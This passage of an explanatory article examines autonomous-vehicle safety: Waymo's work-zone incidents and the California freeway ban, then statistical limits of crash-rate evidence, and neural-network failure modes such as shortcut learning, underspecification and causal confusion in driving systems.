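Despite the precaution, Waymo's robotaxis were entering flooded streets, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in the same month, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers leaves out freeways. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, and by spring 2026 its cars were driving into construction zones.

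NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo cars entered closed work zones. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into lanes with construction in progress. Waymo then restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

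Some of these cars were carrying passengers. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée were in a Waymo in May when it drove into a construction zone and sped up while police pursued it. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area.

The new software was supposed to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo began resuming freeway service on 25 June. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another of its cars on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all lanes at once. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow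 down.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo said the Route 101 events caused no injuries or collisions, and it also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. The ban was still in force on 18 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the ban and cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

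Both things can easily be true, and the DMV's conditions for lifting the ban name situation classes, not miles or crash rates.

The failures also cluster by date. Of the sixteen cars that entered closed zones in the events described here, fifteen did so on just three days. Several human drivers can miss the same badly marked closure too, but people differ in what they notice. Waymo's cars share software and maps, so if one car fails to recognise a closure, the next is likely to have trouble with it as well. Seven entries on one day may therefore be closer to one failure repeated seven times than to seven separate pieces of evidence. Likewise, if a hundred cars avoid one well-marked closure, we learn little about how they would handle a closure with fewer cones.

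### Other makers

Most of the examples in this section involve Waymo, partly because it runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States and has filed detailed recall reports. Companies that drive less have had fewer chances to encounter a flooded road, so a short list of known failures is not evidence that their cars would handle flooding better.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had made the road hard to see. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In each crash, both the software and the supervising driver failed. Glare and fog can impair the driver's eyes and the car's cameras at the same time, so an average over mostly clear days would overstate how well the driver and the software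 make up for each other's failures in these conditions.

Tesla also has the Cybercab, a vehicle designed to operate without a driver. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that NHTSA had opened an investigation into it one day after its launch in Austin. The Cybercab has no long driving record to weigh against that investigation.

### Looking for weak spots in crash data

Cameras, passengers and company monitoring revealed the cases so far one at a time. An earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), looked for weak spots statistically by comparing 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver-assistance systems to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In this method, which comes from medicine, researchers match each case with controls that are similar in chosen respects, then look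 for other features that are more common among the cases.

"A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents" concluded that vehicles with automated driving systems were less likely than human-driven ones to crash in most similar scenarios. The exceptions were dawn or dusk, when their estimated odds of crashing were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles, and turning, when they were 1.98 times as high.

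That figure compares the mix of crashes, not the risk per mile, because the study, like Jang's comparison of crash types, had no mileage data. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 4 of them at dawn or dusk, and an automated fleet has 20 crashes over the same distance. If the odds that one of the fleet's crashes falls at dawn or dusk are 5.25 times the human odds, about 18% of its crashes, or between 3 and 4, happen then. The fleet would have no more crashes at dawn and dusk than the human drivers, and far fewer at other times. A fleet that does an unusually large share of its driving at dusk would also get a high ratio, even if the light gave it no difficulty.

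The result for turning has not held up well either. In Jang's later comparison, crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path were a smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers. The two studies define turning differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. The 2024 study is also dated, since about four-fifths of Waymo's rider-only miles were driven after 2024. Its categories are too broad to show the school bus problem, because "dusk" and "turning" cover thousands of situations that call for different responses.

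### Which part of the system failed?

It would be tempting to blame all these cases on neural networks. The official documents do not support that. They locate the trouble in several places:

| Case | Cause given in the documents | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A changed prediction method set off features meant to avoid blocking priority vehicles | New software |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | A remote agent gave the wrong answer; the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause | None given |
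| Flooded road, April 2026 | The system detected the water, but the car only slowed down | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Work zones in Phoenix, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise ramp closure signs | Better information about closures |
| Work zones in the Bay Area, May 2026 | The system gave other hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both | A halt to freeway driving, then new software |

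The three recall reports do not specify which parts of Waymo's system are learned. Developers usually use a DNN to recognise closure signs and rows of cones, so the Phoenix events are the most likely example of a fault in learned weights. Prediction is often learned too, but the school bus report mentions only that Waymo changed its "method". The priority of one hazard over another might be a number that an engineer chose or a result of training. In the flood case, the system detected the flooding but chose the wrong response.

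Maps and remote staff have mostly been part of the remedies for these failures. After the Phoenix events, Waymo gave its cars better information about planned closures, and the later remedy also lets remote agents help more when a car has entered a work zone. These measures can reduce failures without changing a neural network. But a road crew can close a lane that the map shows as open, and a remote agent can give a wrong answer, as happened on 12 January.

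The school bus fault is the most instructive of the five because it could have occurred even if every part was well made. If the rule about priority vehicles was written down, an inspector would have found a sensible instruction to stay out of a bus's way. An engineer who tested the new prediction method alone might have found it more accurate on average than the old one. The fault appeared when the two worked together in front of a stopped school bus, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed it.

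## How can an average hide a frequent failure, and how much driving would reveal it?

The school bus fault was not visible in Waymo's crash rate. The same can happen in any fleet, with or without neural networks. Simple arithmetic shows how bad a fault can get before it becomes visible in the crash rate.

The earlier sum for harm per mile multiplied exposure eᵢ, conditional failure rate fᵢ and average harm hᵢ for each situation class. To count injury crashes instead of harm in general, let hᵢ now stand for the chance that one wrong response injures somebody. The overall rate of injury crashes per mile is then

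R = e₁f₁h₁ + e₂f₂h₂ + e₃f₃h₃ + …

Outsiders can at best work out R.

### A mistake in one encounter out of five

In this example, the fleet's mileage and crash rate are Waymo's, and the other numbers are hypothetical. The fleet has driven 271.3 million miles with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 182 crashes. Suppose its cars meet a police officer waving traffic through a red light once every 100,000 miles, respond wrongly 20% of the time, and injure someone in 1% of those wrong responses.

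| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 271.3 million ÷ 100,000 | 2,713 |
| Wrong responses | 20% of 2,713 | 543 |
| Injury crashes | 1% of 543 | 5.4 |
| Share of all injury crashes | 5.4 ÷ 182 | 3% |

The cars have ignored or misread a police officer more than 500 times, which has added about five crashes to the total. That total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13, roughly the square root of the count, so two identical fleets could easily differ by more than five crashes.

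Fixing the fault completely would lower the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.65. If the cars instead failed every time, the rate would rise to 0.75, still 80% below the human reference rate of 3.77.

Detecting the fault through the average would take billions of miles of driving. To measure a crash rate to within 3% with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about (1.96 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 4,270 crashes, and this fleet would have to drive 6.4 billion miles to have that many. Even then, the analyst could not tell from a 3% difference whether it came from encounters with police officers or from something else.

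Watching the encounters themselves is much quicker. If the cars fail in 20% of these encounters, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 14 is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. The fleet has that many encounters every 1.4 million miles, but somebody has to record and judge each one.

### What the total does rule out

Even if all 182 injury crashes had involved police officers, at most 6.7% of the 2,713 encounters could have led to an injury. Waymo's total also includes crashes that other drivers caused, so the true share must be lower.

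This is a limit on f × h, the chance that an encounter ends in an injury. It limits the failure rate f only if failing every time would have caused more injury crashes than the fleet had. If 1% of failures injure someone and the cars meet a class less than once every 15,000 miles, they could fail every time without exceeding that total. If the failures never injure anyone, the crash rate does not limit f.

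The limit also applies to many classes together. About 33 faults like the one in the example would account for all 182 crashes, so the fleet can't be handling hundreds of equally common and equally dangerous situations this badly. To that extent, Waymo is right that its rate would be higher if its cars handled many challenging situations badly. But if only one failure in 10,000 injured someone, the fleet could have more than 3,000 such faults with the same crash total.

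### The same cars on different roads

The next table, also hypothetical, shows one unchanged system under four sets of conditions that differ only in the exposures eᵢ. Everything outside the three listed classes adds an assumed 0.05 injury crashes per million miles.

| | Injury crashes per encounter (f × h) | Home city | Home city, rainy season | New city, many roadworks | Freeways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
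| Turns across oncoming traffic, per million miles | 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Closed lanes, per million miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Flooded stretches, per million miles | 1 in 500 | 10 | 150 | 10 | 10 |
| **Injury crashes per million miles (R)** | | **0.67** | **0.95** | **1.07** | **0.37** |

The crash rate rises by 42% in the rainy season and by 60% in the new city, although the cars drive exactly as before. On freeways it falls by almost half, although the cars encounter three times as many closed lanes as at home and handle them no better. The table understates the risk on freeways because it keeps h constant, when a mistake at 65 mph is more likely to hurt someone than the same mistake at a lower speed.

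Leaving San Francisco out of Waymo's figures shows the effect. The city accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Without it, Waymo's injury crash rate is still 0.67, but the human rate drops from 3.77 to 2.49, so the reduction shrinks from 82% to 73%. If Waymo had sent fewer cars to San Francisco and more to Phoenix, its overall reduction would have been lower with the same software.

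*Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving* (Junietz, 2019), a doctoral thesis from Darmstadt, includes a historical example from aviation. According to Airbus data, each new generation of airliner at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, but too few of the new aircraft were flying for this to show in the total accident rate. Within five to ten years, the new generation had the lowest rate. Similarly, a software release that drives badly for a few weeks could go unnoticed in Waymo's pooled total.

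A difference in exposure can even reverse a comparison. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. Here are two invented systems that have each driven 100 million miles:

| | City centre | Suburbs | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 crashes in 80 million miles (1.0 per million) | 4 in 20 million (0.2) | 84 in 100 million (0.84) |
| System B | 30 crashes in 20 million miles (1.5 per million) | 24 in 80 million (0.3) | 54 in 100 million (0.54) |

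System A crashes a third less often than System B in both the city centre and the suburbs. But its overall crash rate is 56% higher, because it does most of its driving in the city centre, where both systems crash more. If the rows were instead two releases of one company's software, the company could replace the better release with the worse one, move its cars to easier streets and report a lower overall crash rate.

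The remedy is to compare the systems on the same mix of roads, as Waymo does when it weights the human crash rate by small areas. But nobody counts how often people encounter flooded roads or police officers directing traffic.

### How many encounters without a failure are enough?

Suppose the cars have met a situation class *n* times and never failed. If their true failure rate is f and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. An analyst can reject a failure rate with 95% confidence if it would produce a clean record at most 5% of the time:

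(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, and for small f the natural logarithm of (1 − f) is nearly −f. The number of encounters is therefore about 3 ÷ f, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| To show a failure rate below | Encounters without a failure | Miles, if the cars meet the class every 5,000 miles | Miles, if every 100,000 miles |
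|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 145,000 | 2.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | 1.5 million | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 million | 300 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 150 million | 3 billion |

The last figure is about eleven times the distance Waymo has driven without a human driver. If, since 2020, its cars had perfectly handled a situation that arises once every 100,000 miles, the record would show only that they fail less than about once in 900 encounters. If a car fails once, showing a failure rate below 1% takes considerably more encounters, 473 in total.

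In the best-known use of this formula, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* how far automated cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

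That question is the easiest of the three because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles. If the cars are only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the imagined fleet.

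Some of these distances seem more achievable now than they did in 2016. Waymo's largest recall so far covered 3,871 vehicles. Driving day and night, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in about four months, though 11 billion miles would still take them 13 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that only 3.9 million miles without an injury would be needed to show that a fleet matches the human injury rate.

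All these distances are for overall rates. A situation that arises once every 100,000 miles would come up only 2,750 times in 275 million miles. A fleet could drive that far without a death and still have failed in most of those encounters.

Utesch and colleagues cite a figure of 6.62 billion kilometres (about 4.1 billion miles), which comes from similar reasoning about fatal accidents on German motorways. Junietz explains that the calculation multiplies the average distance between accidents by a "distance factor". For a perfectly safe system the factor is three, as in the rule of three. It rises to about ten for a system that is really twice as safe as human drivers, because such a system will still have some accidents and needs a longer record to show that it has fewer than people would have had.

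Counting near misses, which are much more frequent than crashes, can reduce the amount of driving needed. A common measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Junietz reviewed many such measures and found that most capture only part of what makes a situation dangerous. Time-to-collision, for example, doesn't measure how hard the crash would be to avoid. It would also miss many school bus violations, since a car that passes a stopped bus while the children are on the pavement isn't about to hit anything. Developers can also increase exposure to rare situations by staging or simulating them.

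### Correlated encounters and changing software

The rule of three assumes that each encounter is an independent test. That assumption can be badly wrong, as it was for the work-zone failures, which clustered on a few days. Suppose a fleet drives past ten lane closures 30 times each and gets every one right. If all 30 cars at a given closure would have done the same thing, the 300 encounters amount to only ten independent observations. They establish that the failure rate is below 26%, whereas 300 independent encounters would have established that it is below 1%.

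Real encounters probably lie somewhere in between. A car that passes the same closure in daylight, at night and behind a lorry gets three rather different views of it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, acknowledge that independence may not hold but consider it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. They applied it to deaths and crashes per mile, where events are rare and scattered. Independence is harder to assume for a single type of situation, because one badly marked closure can produce a whole day's encounters.

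The formula also applies only if the software stays the same. Waymo's faulty release ran on most of the fleet for about eight weeks. At 2 million miles a week, that is about 16 million miles, or 160 encounters with a situation that comes up every 100,000 miles. If all 160 had gone well, the formula would have put the failure rate below 1.9%, and by then Waymo was already installing different software.

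It would be absurd to restart the count and discard 100 million miles of evidence because an update changed a map colour. But the school bus fault also arrived with an update. Miles driven without a failure can't by themselves show how much of the earlier evidence still applies after an update.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Zhao and colleagues try to answer this question with conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before any testing, and then updates these probabilities using the test results. When testing produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a new driving system, and one chosen for convenience may make the result unintentionally optimistic.

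In the conservative version, the assessor has to specify much less. They state how confident they are, say θ = 90%, that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. They also state a minimum possible failure rate, which is above zero because even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim.

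If the test produced no failures and the claim is that the rate is at most p, the worst prior has a simple form. It supposes that a good system only just meets the goal ε and that a bad one is only just worse than p, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. After n miles or encounters without a failure, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

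Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but the assessor needs to show only that it is as safe as they are. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical calculation requires 275 million.

The formula also works for classes of situation. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, with a goal of 0.01%, the confident assessor needs 76 encounters and the doubtful one needs 517, compared with 299 under the rule of three. The saving therefore comes entirely from the confident assessor's 90% prior confidence, which someone has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on relatively simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these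 by conventional methods. This is reasonable for crashes the subsystem can detect in advance, but it helps less with a school bus, because nothing triggers a stop if the car fails to recognise the situation.

Once failures occur, the cautious method needs far more driving than the classical calculation. After 43 deaths, it needs about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion, to support a death rate 20% below the human one. However many miles the system drives without a failure, the method never supports a claim stricter than the original goal.

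To handle updates and new cities, Zhao and colleagues add one more belief, the assessor's confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

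A doubt of just 1% requires 19 million miles of driving. The 170 million miles in the last row is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met a very strict goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

φ needs care when applied to situation classes. Engineers may have excellent reasons to believe that a new release is no worse overall, but much weaker reasons to believe that it is no worse around stopped school buses or on flooded roads. In the summer of 2025, Waymo could reasonably have been 99% sure that its new release would not raise the overall crash rate, and as far as anyone can tell, it would have been right.

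### What a record of failures leaves out

Records of failures are often less detailed than these methods need. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that either allows the car's next move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A detailed log distinguishes these two failures, but a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

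Both logs support the same claim until a failure occurs, but one failure can lead to very different conclusions. A cautious assessor with the coarse log loses some confidence and regains it after enough further successes. An equally cautious assessor with the detailed log may permanently lose all confidence in the system after that one failure, if they believed that an acceptable monitor practically never makes this particular mistake. They can avoid this only by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure separately.

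Few real assessors would be that sceptical, and the method is designed to find the worst belief that fits the stated evidence. The result is still a useful warning, because leaving out detail made the claim look stronger even though the assessor was trying to be careful. Crash totals and miles per disengagement leave out detail in the same way.

Salako and Muhammad also tie their evidence to a narrow "operational slice". Their example is one software version driving in a city on a dry day, at an intersection with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Of the 50,000 decisions in their hypothetical log, two are missed dangers and two are needless interventions. Even for such a narrow slice, someone must determine the right decision in each case, which requires simulation after an intervention, as it does after a disengagement.

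### Situations the fleet has never met

The calculations so far assume that someone has identified the situation class and can count how often it occurs. A class that has never come up in 271.3 million miles probably comes up less than once every 90 million miles, by the rule of three. That would be reassuring if there were only a few such classes.

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often something entirely new will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of classes that have appeared exactly once:

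chance that the next encounter belongs to an unseen class ≈ classes seen exactly once ÷ all encounters

Suppose one encounter is removed from the log at random. If its class appears nowhere else in the log, that class would have been new to someone who had only the remaining encounters. The share of such encounters is therefore a fair guide to how likely the next encounter is to belong to a class not yet in the log.

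Suppose a fleet has logged a million unusual encounters, and 400 of them were each the only one of their kind. Then about one in 2,500 future unusual encounters will be of a new kind. If the fleet drives 2 million miles a week and has an unusual encounter every 100 miles, it will meet about eight new kinds a week. This estimate doesn't predict what they will be or whether the cars will handle them. It also depends on how finely analysts divide encounters into kinds, and it applies only while the fleet keeps driving in the same places.

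A great deal depends on how many rare classes there are. Koopman has argued that they may form a heavy tail, a very large number of situations that are each extremely rare but together fairly common. Compare two imaginary cities in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles:

| | City with few kinds of surprise | City with a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 20 | 50,000 |
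| How often each kind occurs | Every 20 million miles | Every 50 billion miles |
| Surprises in 271 million miles | About 271 | About 271 |
| Kinds met at least once | All 20, almost certainly | About 270 |
| Surprises left after engineers fix every kind they have met | Almost none | More than 99% |

In the city with 20 kinds of surprise, the developers can test, fix and repeat until the cars are very safe. In the other city, they fix some 270 separate problems and the cars meet surprises almost as often as before. Up to that point, both cities could have the same overall crash rate. The Good–Turing estimate would differ between them, because almost every surprise in the log would be a repeat in the first city and almost none in the second. A developer can therefore learn something about the tail of rare situations by checking whether its surprises repeat, and could publish the result without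 revealing how its software works.

Nobody outside the companies knows which city real roads resemble. The school bus and work-zone failures happened in familiar situations that recur, which is mildly encouraging. But recurring failures are also the easiest to discover, so they would make up most of any public list even if rare situations together caused many failures.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call the general problem the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, which makes it hard to train a system for them or to measure how well it handles them. The problem gets worse as the cars improve. Kalra and Paddock had already noticed that the fewer crashes a system has, the farther it must drive before anyone can measure its crash rate.

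If the tail is heavy, much of the remaining risk comes from "unknown unknowns", which Junietz says testers cannot test. The cars will keep meeting new situations, and they will handle them well only if what they learned elsewhere still works.

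## When a neural network drives, how far does success in one situation carry over to another?

A handwritten rule about stopped school buses applies to every stopped school bus, but rules don't help on roads that no programmer foresaw. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a highway bridge whose paving had been patched repeatedly. They expected handwritten rules to work on the smooth part but struggle 50 metres further on. Their PilotNet, a deep neural network that steers from a camera image, drove reasonably well even on a snow-covered road.

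A human learner can hear the school bus rule once and apply it to a bus of a different length or colour. A DNN can also respond sensibly to situations it wasn't trained on, often better than handwritten rules can. But it is hard to predict when it will, because a DNN lacks the shared background that makes people predictable to each other.

### Training rewards the average

To train a network, engineers define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on one example. A program then adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible. Sorted by situation class, that average is

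average loss = Σ pᵢ × Lᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of training examples that belong to class *i* and Lᵢ is the average loss in that class. This resembles the earlier sum for harm per mile, but it has no term for severity. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that standard loss functions weight all examples equally, although some mistakes are much more dangerous than others.

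If one example in 100,000 shows a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and the loss is similar for all examples, halving the loss on the police officer examples lowers the average loss by 0.0005%. A tiny improvement in ordinary lane keeping can lower the average by the same amount.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) report errors separately for three manoeuvres. They trained networks at NVIDIA on up to 8,192 hours of human driving and measured the distance between the end of each network's planned path and the human driver's actual position three seconds later.

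| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.90 m | 0.88 m |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 1.58 m | 1.54 m |
| Turns | 5.2% | 1.79 m | 1.73 m |
| All driving | 100% | 0.94 m | 0.91 m |

The overall error is close to the lane-keeping error, and the error in turns is nearly twice as large, partly because turns are rare and partly because they are harder than driving straight. In a version trained on 512 hours, two extra side-facing cameras reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4–5% but left lane keeping almost unchanged. The overall error barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure might have decided the cameras weren't worth adding.

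Engineers can correct the imbalance once they know about it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, sorted recorded driving into 23 scenario types and picked two that their network handled badly. One was joining a highway from a side road, which had only 643 examples in a training set of 2 million. Raising that to 2,569 without enlarging the whole set reduced the error for this type by 23%. Roughly quadrupling the examples of the other type reduced its error by 33%. That such small additions helped is encouraging for other rare situations, provided someone has labelled them.

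### Shortcuts

A network may also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. In the paper's simplest example, a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned their positions instead of the shapes themselves.

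If nearly all the stopped school buses in a driving network's training data were on residential streets in morning light, the network could learn to rely partly on the street and the light to predict when to brake. Both clues would be missing when a bus stopped on a country road at dusk, so the network might be less likely to brake.

In 2019, Bojarski and colleagues found that their driving network, PilotNet, had learned a shortcut. They tested it in a simulator that replayed video from real drives. When the simulated car strayed from the original car's path, the simulator shifted the image to show the new viewpoint, which distorted anything that stood above the road, such as a lamp post. New versions of the network kept improving in the simulator but became less stable on real roads. They had learned to steer by the distortions, which revealed where the human driver had been.

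To measure this, the team recorded the same road twice, with a human driving first near the left edge of the lane and then near the right edge. A sound network should steer to the same position in both replays. The score was 0% if the human's position did not affect the network's and 100% if the network matched it completely. If the human drove a metre off-centre on each side and the network drove half a metre off-centre on the same side each time, the score was 50%.

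Networks trained to copy the human path often scored above 50%. The team then trained networks on hand-marked lane centres, and these scored below 5% and drove very well on the road. The particular fault in PilotNet, an old lane-keeping system, may never recur. But the fault had raised the simulator's aggregate metric, mean distance between failures, so a team that tested only in the simulator would have kept making the fault worse.

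### Equal scores from different networks

Training usually starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested how much this arbitrary choice matters. They trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 to name the object in a photograph, using identical data and code but different seeds. They also made 30 versions of a larger network, BiT, for the same task, which differed only in the last stage of training.

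| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | BiT: average accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |

The 50 copies score about equally well on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread in their scores is about 20 times as wide, and their ordinary scores are little help in predicting which copy will do best. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but may behave very differently elsewhere.

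A company could therefore retrain its perception network on the same data, get the same average precision and end up with a car that responds differently to a school bus in heavy rain. The percentages don't apply to today's cars, because the tested networks are several years old and process only single photographs, whereas a car combines many images and often several kinds of sensor. But two networks can still have the same average precision and different weaknesses.

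### Learning the wrong cause

In imitation learning, engineers train a network to do what a human driver did in the same situation. The network receives the driver's actions but not the reasons for them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network may learn to brake only when it is on. Such a network would match the driver's braking well on recorded drives, but it would not start braking when it controlled the car, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake.

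Extra information can make a neural network drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where one network saw only the current scene and another also saw the car's recent path. The second network predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 compared with 0.99. But when the networks drove, the second needed 2.9 interventions and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 1.3 and 3.4 for the first. These figures varied widely, so the difference in collisions alone would be weak evidence.

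*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats reliance on the previous action as a widespread form of this problem. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for one minute, with ten decisions a second. A network that repeats its last action is right 599 times out of 600. Its only mistake is failing to move when the light turns green, but a car driven this way would never leave the light. Naumann and colleagues left the car's past movements out of their network's input for a similar reason.

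School buses could cause the same confusion. If human drivers usually reach a stopped bus behind a queue of other cars, a network could learn to stop for the queue rather than the bus. It would match the human driver in most recordings but drive past the bus whenever no cars were waiting ahead.

### Errors that compound

An open-loop evaluation runs the network on recorded driving and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. The recording continues along the human's path whatever the network does. In a closed-loop evaluation, the network steers a real or simulated car, so a small steering error changes the next camera images. After several such errors, the car may be at an angle or in a position that no careful driver ever got into, so the training data contain no example of how to recover.

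Suppose two networks each make a mistake in one second out of 1,000, but one recovers immediately and the other never recovers. In a 100-second drive, the first drives badly for 0.1 seconds on average, and the second for about 5 seconds. For short drives, the average time spent driving badly grows with the length of the drive for the first network and with the square of the length for the second, although both are equally good until their first mistake.

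Bojarski and colleagues tested an early version of PilotNet on a small wheeled robot, which followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The training images included views from too far left and too far right, but none in which the robot pointed in the wrong direction. After the team added rotated images with the appropriate steering corrections, the robot stayed on the path.

Naumann and colleagues also let some of their networks steer a simulated car on two quiet highway routes. In the open-loop tests, which compared the networks' output with recorded driving, the networks kept improving up to 8,192 hours of training data. In the closed-loop tests, where the networks steered, they stopped improving after 256 hours, when the car was covering about 1 kilometre between departures from the road. Better imitation of recorded driving therefore doesn't necessarily keep a car on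 the road for longer. The 1 kilometre figure is not a limit for DNNs in general, because the system was deliberately simple and PilotNet had averaged about 500 kilometres between takeovers on real highways in 2020.

### Scenes that look alike to people

Geirhos and colleagues list image changes that can completely alter a network's answer even though people still recognize the object easily. Examples include shifting the image by a few pixels, rotating it and adding a little noise. The networks in the table above also performed worse on pixelated images, and even the larger BiT lost about 31 percentage points.

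Bojarski and colleagues trained PilotNet for a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017, on the demonstration course and during unusually rainy weather. Shortly before the demonstration, the sun came out and PilotNet drove worse. Then somebody changed the fences and banners around the course, and the car no longer stayed in its lane. A human driver would have considered it the same course. The team quickly retrained the network for the new light and surroundings, and the car carried hundreds of passengers without further trouble.

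The opposite mistake is to treat different things as the same. Abrecht and colleagues give the arrival of electric scooters as an example, since a detector trained on data without scooters would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The car would detect the rider, but if it predicts walking pace, it may pull out in front of them.

### Why a short driving test works for people

A driving test may not include a flooded road, a police officer directing traffic or a school bus, but passing it still allows a candidate to drive in all of these situations. The examiner can rely on the years of experience that candidates bring to the test, and on the fact that people who handle one situation well tend to handle others well. Someone who notices that a cyclist is about to swerve will probably notice when a pedestrian is about to step out, because both require attention to what other people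 are doing.

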